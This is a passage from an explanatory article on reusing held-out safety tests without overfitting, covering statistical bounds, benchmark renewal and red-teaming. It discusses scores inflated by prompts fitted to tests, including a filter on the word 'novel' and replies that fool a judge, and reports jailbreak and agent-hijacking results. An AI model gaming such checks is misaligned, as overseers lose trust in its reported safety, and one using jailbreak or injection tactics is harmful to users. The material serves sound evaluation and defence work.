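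Suppose the pharmacy allows up to ten uses of the gate and stops at the first pass. The developers submit a first prompt. If it passes, they stop. If it fails, they write a second prompt, and since "fail" is the only message that leads to a second prompt, there is only one second prompt they could have written. The same applies at every step, so the gate can reach at most ten prompts. With *k* possible prompts and *n* tests, the bound given earlier for prompts fixed in advance has a margin of √(ln(40*k*) / (2*n*)) at 95% confidence. With ten prompts and 300 tests,

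√(ln(400) / 600) ≈ 0.100, or 10.0 points.

Now suppose the developers keep working after a pass, perhaps because the pharmacy wants a new feature, and use the same gate for the next version. They may write one prompt after a pass and a different one after a fail. There is one possible first prompt, two possible second prompts, four possible third prompts, and so on up to 512 possible tenth prompts. The total is 1,023, which Renggli and colleagues' formula rounds up to 2¹⁰, and the margin is

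√(ln(40 × 1,024) / 600) ≈ 0.133, or 13.3 points.

The developers can draw on anything else when they write each prompt, including the development set, customer complaints and guesswork, because the count only has to cover what they learn from the gate.

The margins are also wider than necessary near 100%, because Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the noisiest case, a pass rate of 50%. For a perfect score, we can use the rule of three with the same counts. The chance that any of *k* prompts with a failure rate above *p* passes all *n* tests is at most *k*(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly (3 + ln *k*)/*n*.

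| Use of the 300 tests | Possible prompts | Margin on any score | Failure rate limit after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one run | 1 | 7.8 points | 1.0% |
| Ten uses, stopping at the first pass | 10 | 10.0 points | 1.8% |
| Ten uses, stopping at the second pass | 55 | 11.3 points | 2.3% |
| Ten uses, reacting to every verdict | 1,023 | 13.3 points | 3.3% |
| Ten uses, seeing every score | about 2 × 10²² | 30.3 points | 16.6% |

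The last row shows why the gate should report only pass or fail, not a score. A score out of 300 can take 301 values, so each use multiplies the number of possible prompts by 301 instead of 2.

Requiring a perfect score, though, would lead a team to reject many decent prompts and use up its ten attempts, because a prompt that fails 1% of the time passes all 300 tests in only 5% of runs. If the gate allows three failures, the same prompt passes about 65% of the time. The upper limit on the failure rate of a prompt that passes within ten attempts is then 3.6%, assuming the team stops at the first pass.

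Reusing the whole set works better than dividing it into single-use pieces. If the pharmacy split its 300 tests into ten sets of 30 and used each set once, the margin on each score would be about 32 points, compared with 13.3 points if it reused the full set and reacted to every verdict.

These figures are all worst-case guarantees, and the typical error is smaller. If ten prompts would each pass 90% of all questions and their errors on the tests are independent, the best of the ten scores will, on average, be less than 3 points too high. A pharmacy that sees 97% after a few honest attempts can't use the general margin alone to rule out a true pass rate of 87%, but it has no reason to think the rate is that low.

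### The Ladder and Thresholdout

Researchers have designed gates that reveal more than a verdict while still limiting overfitting. Blum and Hardt's Ladder is the simplest. Translated from error rates into pass rates, it works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 5 points, and starts with no best score.
2. A developer submits a prompt, and the program scores it privately on the held-out tests.
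3. If the score beats the best published one by more than the step size, the program rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step size and publishes it as the new best.
4. If not, the program publishes the old best score again.

With a step size of 5 points, the published score can rise only about 20 times, however many prompts the developers submit. This limits the number of possible sequences of published scores, and the Ladder's guarantee comes from counting them. The error on the best score so far grows with the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test cases. The guarantee doesn't cover the other prompts' scores, so it is consistent with a proof that no efficient method can give accurate scores for very large numbers of adaptively chosen models.

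This tradeoff works well on a leaderboard with thousands of submissions. Blum and Hardt used real submissions to a Kaggle competition to test a version that doesn't require choosing a step size. Its rankings were close to Kaggle's own, with no statistically significant differences. It also held up well against their majority-vote attack.

The Ladder's guarantee is of little use to the pharmacy. With 300 tests and ten prompts, the theorem allows an error of about 45 points even with the best step size, while publishing all ten scores has a guaranteed margin of 30 points. By these formulas, the Ladder does better only after about two dozen submissions, when both margins are above 45 points. The pharmacy would need about 26,000 tests to bring the Ladder's guaranteed error for ten prompts down to 10 points.

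Small samples also caused problems in practice. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) attacked the Ladder on regression tasks, where entrants predict a number. The attacker submits one model for each feature in the data and notes which submission last changed the published score. The attacker then keeps that submission's feature, tries every other feature alongside it, and repeats.

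In a simulation, the researchers split 120 samples with 1,000 features each into training, public and final sets, and shuffled the answers so that no feature had any real predictive value. After ten rounds, the error on the public set had fallen to about 0.4, while the expected error on the final set was close to 1, the level for a useless model. The attack also worked on brain-scan data from 628 people, split roughly into thirds. The public set therefore had roughly 200 people, about as many as the pharmacy has development tests. A stricter standard for what counts as an improvement reduced the overfitting a lot.

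This was a deliberate attack with no limit on submissions, and the simulation used almost 10,000, so a pharmacy that allows only ten uses has already blocked it. The researchers' fix was to publish an average over random resamples of the test results, which hides small differences. Hardt's later Shaky Ladder adds random noise instead and guarantees a smaller error on large test sets, shrinking roughly as *n*^−0.4 rather than *n*^−0.33. He also proved that no method whose published scores stay close to the measured ones can beat the older rate. But at 300 tests, the constants in the Shaky Ladder's guarantee are so large that it allows an error of more than 100 points.

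Thresholdout, from Dwork and colleagues, compares two scores for every prompt:

1. The program scores the prompt on the development set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two scores are within a threshold of each other, with some random noise added to the comparison, it returns the development score. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they are further apart, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
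4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The number of questions a developer can ask this way can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them involve overfitting. This is possible because a reply of "your score is about right" reveals very little about the held-out set.

But prompts patched against failed tests will usually be among those few. The pharmacy's assistant scores 100% on its development set and about 90% on unseen tests, so the gap for nearly every submission would exceed a threshold of a few points and use up a unit of budget. The theorem as stated also requires an impractical number of held-out tests, about a million for each unit of budget with ten prompts and a 10-point tolerance. Dwork and colleagues were proving how the requirement grows, so a smaller set might work, but their result gives no assurance for 300 tests.

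They also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, which answers yes or no questions about the held-out set and stops after giving one of those answers a fixed number of times. Retiring the gate at the second pass is a small example. A simple gate like this suits the pharmacy better than either of the more elaborate methods, because ten uses are too few for their advantages to appear.

### Limits built into continuous testing

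Renggli and colleagues built ease.ml/ci, a system that applies the counting argument for teams that retest a machine learning model after every change. The person in charge of testing specifies a condition, such as "at least 80% accurate, give or take 5 points", the confidence required, and how many times the test set will be used. The system calculates how many tests the set needs, counts each use, and raises an alarm when no uses are left.

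It has three feedback settings. Developers can see every verdict, see none because the results go to an email account they can't access, or see verdicts until the first pass, which triggers a request for a new test set. The third setting needs no more tests than the second, for the same reason that the pharmacy has ten prompts instead of 1,023, but it may use up a set after one or two submissions.

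For 32 uses, the basic method needs these numbers of tests to check a model's accuracy:

| Confidence | Margin | Developers see no verdicts | Developers see every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 points | 404 | 1,340 |
| 99.99% | 5 points | 2,536 | 6,279 |
| 99.99% | 1 point | 63,381 | 156,956 |

Reusing one set takes 6,279 tests, while using a new set every time would take about 81,000. To get a 1-point margin with less work, the system relies on successive versions of a model usually agreeing on most answers. If no more than 10% of the answers change, comparing the old and new versions is less noisy, and 67,000 tests are enough for 32 visible verdicts on whether the new version is better. Only the changed answers need checking, so a team can label about 2,200 examples for each new version instead of labeling the whole set in advance.

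The researchers tried the system on eight successive versions of a model that recognised emotions in text messages, using 5,509 test items. Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 items for a 2-point margin, but these shortcuts made 5,509 enough. The system kept the seventh version and rejected the eighth under all three conditions. The developer would have preferred the eighth, but the test accuracy supported the system's choice.

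This would take a safety team more work. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels per month practical, but they assume two seconds per label, and their labels can be reused because the right category for a message doesn't depend on the model. When the pharmacy changes its prompt, the assistant writes new replies that someone has to judge. At a minute per reply, a pharmacist would take about 105 hours to read 6,279 of them for each version. A program can quickly check whether the assistant switched between refusing and answering, but it may miss a dangerous dose inside an answer. A model judge can read every reply, but it makes errors of its own. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) describes a companion system that warns developers of overfitting, and reports that it needs test sets a tenth the size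 of those that resampling methods need. Smaller test sets would reduce the work, but someone would still have to judge the new replies after each prompt change.

ease.ml/ci's handling of doubtful results does carry over. The user decides in advance whether a result counts as a pass or a fail when its margin of error extends to both sides of the passing standard. A safety gate should normally count such a result as a fail.

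Comparing each version only with the previous one also lets small losses add up. If the gate passes any prompt that scores no more than 1 point below the last, ten approved changes could lower the score by 10 points without a single failure. Biostatisticians call this *bio-creep* in drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the last approved one and then becomes the comparison for the next. The same drift can occur when makers of medical software modify an algorithm repeatedly. They often have to retest on the same patients because new ones with confirmed diagnoses are hard to find, which adds the feedback problem. The count of possible versions deals with the feedback problem, and comparing every version with a fixed standard or the original product deals with the drift.

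### Running the gate

Someone who doesn't edit the prompt should hold the gate and final sets. Renggli and colleagues separate an integration team, which supplies the tests and sets the standard, from the development team, though they admit that the two may be the same people in practice. At the pharmacy, the holder could be a pharmacist who doesn't report to whoever wants the launch. A lone developer can still hold tests back by having someone else write them and then running them without reading them, but this takes discipline.

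An outside organisation can hold tests for many developers at once. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that in 2026 the US standards agency NIST began a voluntary programme that scores models on blind test data. NIST warned against reading too much into early results because the programme starts with only a few datasets and tasks. Developers may also not want to hand over their models to a tester who may not want to share the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments for proprietary benchmarks. The pharmacy has a smaller version of this problem, since running its tests on a vendor's model sends the questions to the vendor. It should at least check that the vendor won't train on them.

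After a failure, the holder should ideally tell the developers only "fail", because even a little extra detail widens the margin on the overall score. If the gate gave separate verdicts on overdoses, drug interactions, privacy and over-refusal, each use would have 16 possible outcomes, and the margin after ten uses would rise from 13.3 to about 22 points. The separate verdicts may still be worth giving, because developers who know that the problem is privacy can write new privacy tests. Without that detail, they may waste several attempts on the wrong thing.

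No useful count covers what developers learn from reading the failed tests themselves. Handing over the failures and keeping the rest of the test set also inflates later scores. Suppose the first prompt fails 30 of the 300 tests, and the holder moves those 30 into the development set. The same prompt already passed the remaining 270, so it would now score close to 100% without any edit. Adding 30 new tests barely helps, since a prompt with a true pass rate of 90% would pass about 27 of them and score about 297 out of 300, or 99%.

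Sometimes the developers have to see a failure anyway, for instance because the live assistant has the same fault and is recommending a lethal dose. The holder should then show it to them and retire the whole gate set. The other reasons for retiring it are simpler:

- The team has used up the number of runs it fixed in advance. Resubmitting an unchanged prompt counts as a run, because the model's answers vary and a second attempt is another chance to be lucky.
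- A prompt has passed, if the pharmacy chose the plan that stops at the first pass.
- Someone who edits the prompt has read the tests, or the tests have leaked.

In Renggli and colleagues' system, the developers then get the old test set to use in building the next version. The pharmacy would gain 300 development tests, which could expose faults that the first 200 missed, and would need to write a new held-out test.

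### What official guidance asks

The most specific official advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes in ten jurisdictions, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says evaluators who adjust prompts should do so on different data from the set they report results on. It calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the process.

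The document also recommends three sets, but they differ from the pharmacy's. A handful of items, perhaps two to five, are for manual experiments. A tuning set with 70% to 80% of the items is for adjusting prompts and settings, and an evaluation set with the remaining 20% to 30% is only for the reported result. Evaluators shouldn't look at the evaluation set while tuning. This set corresponds to the pharmacy's final set, but nothing corresponds to the gate, so the document doesn't cover how many results a team can safely get from a hidden set.

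The document calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. The same is true of the held-out sets. If a system passes every test, a held-out set of 2,000 (20% of 10,000) puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.15%, while a set of 160 (20% of the pharmacy's 800) puts it at about 1.9%.

The guidance is also limited to tests of what a model *can* do. It excludes the tests the pharmacy needs, which are tests of safeguards and of how a model tends to behave. Its reason for splitting the data still applies, because overfitting to a safety test makes a model look safer than it is, just as overfitting to a capability test makes it look more capable. The guidance also advises evaluators to document each change to a prompt and label each run as debugging, development or final. A team with such a log can count how often it has used its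 gate.

The network's document builds on a US draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 2026 and lists companies that deploy AI among the intended readers. According to a public comment titled *NIST benchmark reliability*, the draft's introduction puts the focus on capabilities but notes that many of the practices apply to other model properties, such as robustness.

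In Europe, the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets requirements for companies that build the most powerful models, not for a pharmacy that uses one. According to the international network's summary, the chapter's Appendix 3 requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results hold in real conditions.

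## Does replacing the tests regularly solve the problem?

Replacing the tests gives a team a fair score each time new ones arrive, but the team can still fit the prompt to them afterwards. Suppose the pharmacy writes 300 new tests every quarter and its developers read the failures in the first week. The first run gives a fair score, but every later score that quarter is a development score because the developers have seen the failures. How much the team learns from the first run depends on how the new tests differ from the old ones.

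### Three kinds of replacement

A team can reword its old tests, write new tests in the same families, or write tests in new families.

Rewording a test might change "for a novel I'm writing" to "for a book I'm working on". This exposes a prompt that contains approved replies to the exact text of the tests, and sometimes a model that memorised a published version. New tests in the same family might keep the novel but ask about other drugs. They show whether a prompt passed by luck on particular questions, but the filter that blocks the word "novel" still passes them all. That filter would fail a rewording that drops the word, or a new family such as the screenplay requests.

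| Source of the inflated score | Rewordings | New tests, old families | New families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved replies to the exact test text | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Choosing the luckiest of many prompts | Partly exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Blocking the word "novel" | Exposed if the word changes | Missed | Exposed |
| Closing advice that fools the judge | Missed | Missed | Missed |

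The last row is a reason to recheck the judge whenever the tests change.

### Renewal in practice

LiveBench, a benchmark of abilities such as mathematics and coding, uses all three kinds. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes about 1,000 questions in 18 tasks. Some are recent competition problems, reworded, with their answers reordered. For another task, a program inserts typos into new research abstracts, so the organisers can easily make more questions of the same kind. The first monthly update added a task with 50 questions on spatial reasoning.

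Each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, so the whole set turns over in roughly six months. The organisers start with the oldest and easiest tasks, and they keep new questions private for a month. That leaves about a sixth of the benchmark private at any time, which is too little to protect the overall score. If a developer fitted a model perfectly to the public questions, but it would get only 60% of unseen ones right, it would score

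5/6 × 100 + 1/6 × 60 ≈ 93%.

A team that replaces its safety tests gradually should therefore report the score on the new ones separately.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry nonprofit MLCommons, relies more on secrecy. According to *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), version 1.0 has 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons divided the prompts at random into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each. Developers can get the whole practice set on request, and a tenth of it is public. The official set stays confidential, and developers can't run it on demand. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts to rotate in, and says it compares results on new and old prompts to look for signs of a leak.

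The rules require a developer who adds a new system prompt to a tested product to present the product as untested. By that standard, each of the pharmacy's patches would invalidate its last official result.

Both sets came from one pool, so the official prompts are mostly new tests from the same families. Three suppliers each wrote about a third of the prompts and could write some as variants of a single seed, so variants of the same seed may appear in both sets. A filter fitted to the suppliers' habits would probably do well on both.

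MLCommons has since added a benchmark of jailbreak attempts, which is closer to a new family of tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are harder by design, so the drop doesn't show that anyone had fitted a model to the ordinary prompts.

MLCommons (2026) now plans to replace prompts based on their results rather than on fixed dates. Signs that a prompt needs replacing include that nearly every system passes it, that it no longer separates safer systems from less safe ones, or that its results duplicate those of another prompt. After each change, MLCommons would recheck the balance of hazards and difficulty across the prompts.

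JBDistill, introduced in *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025), automates more of the work. The researchers started with 200 harmful requests and used existing attack programs to produce many disguised versions. They tried these on four small development models and kept the 500 that worked on the most models. Some prompts will have been selected by luck, so the researchers tested the set on ten other models. The selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts picked at random from the same pool.

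They then built another version that had no prompts in common with the first. The ten models ranked in nearly the same order, with only 4 of the 45 pairs reversed. Both versions used the same goals and attack methods, so this is evidence only about replacing prompts within the same families. The benchmark also has no harmless requests, so a team would need other tests to detect over-refusal.

The pharmacy could use the same selection method and choose new tests that several other assistants fail. Tests chosen because its own assistant fails them would be less useful for measuring progress, as the next experiment shows.

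### Harder tests or overfitting?

AgenticEval, formerly SafeEvalAgent, uses language models to turn a regulation into a list of rules and write a group of tests for each rule. A model judges the answers, and the system then analyzes the failures and targets them in the next round of tests. *AgenticEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 passed 72.5% of the tests based on the EU AI Act in the first round and 36.4% in the final round.

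This fall happened because the system wrote the tests to exploit GPT-5's failures, so they became harder for GPT-5. It isn't adaptive overfitting, since GPT-5 stayed the same throughout and nobody had edited a prompt to pass the first round.

It is less clear how much of the fall came from that targeting. When the researchers switched off the analysis of failures, GPT-5 scored 48.6%, which suggests the analysis accounts for about 12 points of the 36-point fall. They describe the reduced version as a static audit, so it's puzzling that GPT-5 scored 24 points lower on it than in the first round of the full version. The judge also disagreed with human reviewers on about 12% of a sample of EU AI Act tests, though that alone is unlikely to explain a change this large.

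A tool like this can find real faults, but its score is a poor measure of how often customers would run into them. The tool also gives the next prompt an unfair advantage. Suppose two prompts each fail on 10% of customers' questions, but different ones. On tests aimed at the first prompt's failures, the first might score 40% and the second 85%. The pharmacy would then report a large improvement, although the two prompts are equally safe.

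### Comparing this quarter with last quarter

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant scores 96% on the first quarter's tests and 91% on the second quarter's. Either the assistant got worse or the tests got harder, and the two scores alone don't show which. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) makes the converse point that identical scores on different questions can represent different levels of ability.

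The simplest remedy is to run the old prompts on the new tests, before anyone patches against them and with the same model throughout:

| | First quarter's tests | Second quarter's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, written before either set | 82% | 78% |
| First quarter's prompt | 96% | 88% |
| Second quarter's prompt | not run | 91% |

On the second quarter's tests, the new prompt beats the previous one by 3 points, so the assistant seems to have improved, although with 300 tests that is a net gain of only nine, which could be luck. The first quarter's prompt scored 8 points lower on the new tests than on the first quarter's tests. The original prompt, which nobody had fitted to either set, scored 4 points lower. Harder tests therefore explain about half of the 8-point drop, and overfitting the other half.

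That subtraction is correct only if harder tests lower both prompts' scores by the same number of points, which may not be true near 100%. The original prompt's failure rate rose by about a fifth, from 18% to 22%. If harder tests raised the other prompt's failure rate by the same proportion, it would go from 4% to about 5%, and overfitting would explain about 7 of the 8 points.

Scores from different versions of larger benchmarks are also hard to compare. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared six models' scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. The gaps between models were about 1.3 times as large on the harder test in percentage points, but about the same size on both tests in log-odds. The paper estimates that checking a link between two versions' scores for a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31 systems scored on both. The pharmacy has only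 two prompts scored on both test sets, so its adjustment is rough.

Rerunning an old prompt also requires the old model. If the vendor has withdrawn it, the pharmacy can use a method from school exams and repeat some questions across several versions of the test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that two versions can be linked by either shared questions or shared test-takers. Sharing test-takers is much easier with models, since few people could sit every version of an exam.

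For example, the pharmacy could include the same 100 secret tests every quarter. If the assistant passes 92 of them both times but does worse on the new tests, the new tests are probably harder. If it passes 92 and then 87, the assistant may have got worse. But if nine of the secret tests went from pass to fail and four went the other way, the standard error on the five-point drop would be about 3.6 points, so even 100 repeated tests can miss a real decline or suggest a false one.

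The tests common to the old and new sets must also stay secret. If developers patch against them, or the vendor trains on them, the assistant improves on those tests alone and the new ones look harder than they are. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) recommends filtering the common tests before using them and including the uncertainty in the link between the two sets in later comparisons.

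AILuminate's grades partly correct for changes in test difficulty. A system earns "Good" if its rate of unsafe replies is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference based on two of the safest small open models. If new prompts are harder, the reference will usually do worse too, so the grade should move less than the raw score. But open models are likely to get safer, which would make "Good" harder to earn.

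If nothing links two versions of a test, it's better not to compare their scores. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, allows comparisons only within one official release, because even a fix to a task or a website can change the scores. *“LLM Agent Performance” Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) advises either running the same systems on both versions or treating the versions as separate benchmarks.

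### Why repeated searches for failures can stall

In some benchmarks, people look for inputs that fool the current model, developers add those inputs to the training data for a new model, and the cycle repeats. *Dynabench* (2021) grew out of such projects, which aimed to replace fixed tests with ones that keep changing. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), Shirali, Abebe and Hardt proved that progress under this design can stall after three rounds.

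Their model works as follows:

1. Developers train a classifier whose error rate on the current data is at most ε.
2. Testers find all the inputs in the population that the classifier gets wrong.
3. The next round's data is a mixture of the original data and the failures from every round so far.
4. The final system takes a majority vote of the classifiers from all the rounds.

If training were perfect (ε = 0), three rounds would be enough to remove every error. Each new classifier would be right on every input that earlier classifiers got wrong, so no two classifiers would share a mistake and the vote would always be correct.

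With imperfect training, three rounds reduce the error to the order of ε², as long as the original data resembles the population. If ε is 10%, the error is about 1%, ignoring a constant factor. More rounds may not help, because for any number of rounds and any weights in the mixture or the vote, Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the error is at least ε²/8.

Later classifiers can fail on examples that earlier ones had learned to classify correctly. After nine rounds, an equal mixture of the original data and the nine sets of failures has ten parts, so a classifier with a 10% error rate could get one of those sets entirely wrong and still meet the standard.

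Shirali and colleagues assume unlimited data and testers who miss nothing. This strengthens their negative result, because real projects have less data and less reliable testers. But the theorem shows only that progress can stall. To see how often it does, they simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 images and 50 times on pairs of sentences. The average error levelled off above zero, even though they had kept only examples that an earlier model had classified correctly.

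Evidence from real testers is somewhat more encouraging. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), paid workers wrote 550 examples per round for 20 rounds. The researchers stopped when performance on their validation sets began to level off, so the gains seem to have lasted well beyond three rounds.

The theorem is about training classifiers and combining them by vote, whereas the pharmacy ships one prompt and can rerun every old test after each patch. The assistant can still regress in a similar way. If the suite grows to 20 families of equal size and the pass mark is 95%, the assistant can fail every test in one family and still pass overall. A separate pass mark for each family would prevent that.

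The theorem is also about whether the cycle produces better systems, not whether each new score is accurate. The assistant could stop improving even if new tests still measured it accurately.

Wrong or disputed labels cause another problem. Shirali and colleagues suppose that a share δ of the inputs has random labels, with δ larger than ε. No classifier can reliably get those inputs right, so testers keep finding them. As a result, these inputs make up a substantial part of the data for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. At the pharmacy, questions pharmacists disagree on, such as the worried parent's question about paracetamol, could accumulate in the same way and take up more and more of the developers' time.

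In theory, a more complicated design reduces the error further, to the order of ε³. It runs three groups of three rounds, takes a vote within each group and then a vote among the groups. Shirali and colleagues warn that it would be hard to organise. Drawing questions from new sources, as LiveBench does, avoids accumulating disputed failures, but it may find fewer of the system's weaknesses.

### Cost, labels and leaks

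White and colleagues keep LiveBench affordable by testing at most 50 models on about 200 new questions a month, many of which a program can generate. Safety tests usually take more work. If a pharmacist needs 20 minutes to write and check each one, 300 new tests a quarter would take 400 hours a year. MLCommons also needs agreements with the companies whose models it tests, because thousands of harmful requests would otherwise set off the companies' abuse detection.

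New tests also bring new marking errors. Ghosh and colleagues say the judge is the largest source of error they have seen in AILuminate, and MLCommons cites an estimate that disagreement among judges on individual tests accounts for 44% to 61% of the variance in safety measurements. Discarding disputed tests makes the scores more consistent, but it can remove the borderline cases that matter most. In the 20-round study, researchers had other workers check each label and dropped examples with low agreement. They dropped examples written to fool a model slightly more often than other examples. MLCommons plans to send difficult cases to human reviewers instead of discarding them.

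Programs that write tests can also produce new tests that are too similar to the old ones. A language model asked for 300 new overdose questions may return the old ones with different drug names. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues checked JBDistill for one kind of bias by removing the Llama or Gemma models from development. Success rates on other models from the same families changed by less than two points. This suggests that the choice of models introduced little bias, but the attack methods stayed the same, so every version of the test would miss any weakness that those methods miss. MLCommons relied on three contracted suppliers for its first prompts and now wants volunteers and members of the public to contribute too, partly for variety.

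Retired tests can end up in training data. White and colleagues eventually publish all of LiveBench's questions, so a new model may do well on an old version because it trained on those questions. It is therefore safer to run an old system on new tests than a new system on old ones.

Unpublished tests can also leak through the vendor. Isaac and colleagues are piloting secure environments at Google DeepMind that should keep a hidden test set useful for longer. The pilot covers only one Gemini Flash Lite model, so for now most teams have to assume that every run exposes their tests.

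## How fresh does red-teaming need to be?

Red-teaming is the search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a system misbehave. It gives evidence about the current system only if the testers try tactics that the developers haven't patched against. Applying old tactics to new requests often isn't enough. New testers seem to be a good source of new tactics, though the evidence for that is weaker.

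Suppose the pharmacy pays four people to attack its assistant for a week, and they get 60 dangerous replies. The developers patch the prompt and add the 60 conversations to their regression tests. A month later, the assistant passes all 60. This shows that the patches work on those conversations and that later edits haven't undone them. It is poor evidence about what the four testers would find if they came back, because they would drop the attacks that no longer work and try others. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences that looked strong against fixed sets of attacks did much worse against attackers who adapted to them.

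Some developers now test against both old and new attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran regression tests on the jailbreaks it had found in earlier testing periods, then started new searches with its latest automated attackers.

### Old attacks on new tasks

A new red-team test can differ from the old ones in its input, its tactic or the person who wrote it. The pharmacy's testers could try a known pretext with a different drug, or invent a new one. The pharmacy could also hire testers who have never seen the assistant.

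The clearest evidence that tactics matter comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It describes tests of whether planted instructions, known as prompt injections, could hijack an AI agent. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the agent's tasks and holding out others. On the held-out tasks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

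If CAISI had only written new tasks and reused the old attacks, the agent would have looked fairly safe. The new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces that the team hadn't used to develop them. But new people helped design the new tactics, so the experiment can't separate the effect of new people from the effect of new tactics. It also covered only one model.

A team can also get new tactics from other people's red-teaming, though their usefulness depends on which models they worked against. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way around. A pharmacy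 that tests its assistant with attacks collected from weaker models may therefore learn very little.

### What new testers find

Anthropic twice invited outsiders to attack the filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to every question on a list of forbidden ones. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months in the first round, and none of them found one. In the second round, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in a week. No entry succeeded in the first five days, but one had by the end of the week.

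It's tempting to conclude that new people found what the first group had missed. However, Anthropic had also changed the filters so that they refused fewer harmless requests, and had cut the list from ten questions to eight. An automatic grader gave the second group quick feedback on their answers. Chance is another possible explanation. If one tester in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, the probability that none of 183 testers does is

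(338/339)¹⁸³ ≈ 58%.

So the two results would be unsurprising even if the filters and the testers had been equally good both times. They show that 3,000 hours without a success is only weak evidence that the next 3,700 hours will pass without one.

More recent models have been through several rounds of testing before launch. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used human experts, outside testers and over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of automated search for universal jailbreaks. Penligent, a security company, citing the model's system card, reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the ones it knew about, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar methods.

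This is probably the best evidence that one round of fixes doesn't fix everything. It doesn't show that outsiders found what 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search had missed, because some of that search may have come after their tests.

The same model family did well in another outside test. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but that breaking those of Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300. OpenAI's fixes may have worked, or UK AISI's testers may have been more persistent or more skilled at this kind of attack. If a buyer had seen only one of these results, their impression of GPT-5.6 would depend heavily on which one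 it was.

Repeated rounds can still show progress if testers record their effort. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second system's took more than seven hours and a new method. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so recording only whether each system was broken would not have shown this roughly fortyfold improvement. The improvement was uneven, and testers often found it much easier to get harmful answers on subjects other than biology.

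Comparisons between rounds are less reliable when the testers have had time to practise. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a 2025 competition that introduced new kinds of harmful task each week for four weeks. OpenAI's o3 joined late, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. Similarly, if the pharmacy's testers do better in their second week, the assistant may be no worse.

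### People and programs

An automated attacker might keep a team's tests fresh, because programs can search far more often than people. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated approaches had higher success rates than manual ones on most of the challenges it compared. Automated approaches were best at systematic searches, while people sometimes did better on challenges that needed creative reasoning.

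Such comparisons depend heavily on who the people are. As *The Attacker Moves Second* points out, open competitions attract many beginners, so the average entrant's results are a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do. Programs often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people, so success per attempt is a misleading measure. The pharmacy would do better to compare how many new families of failure each method finds for the same money.

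An automated attacker can also become repetitive as it improves. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one small open model to attack another over 12 rounds, rewarding it only for success. Tava measured variety by how much eight attacks with the same harmful goal differed in meaning. By the end, the attacker had lost 37% to 39% of its original variety in each of three runs. Its success rate against the original, untrained defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

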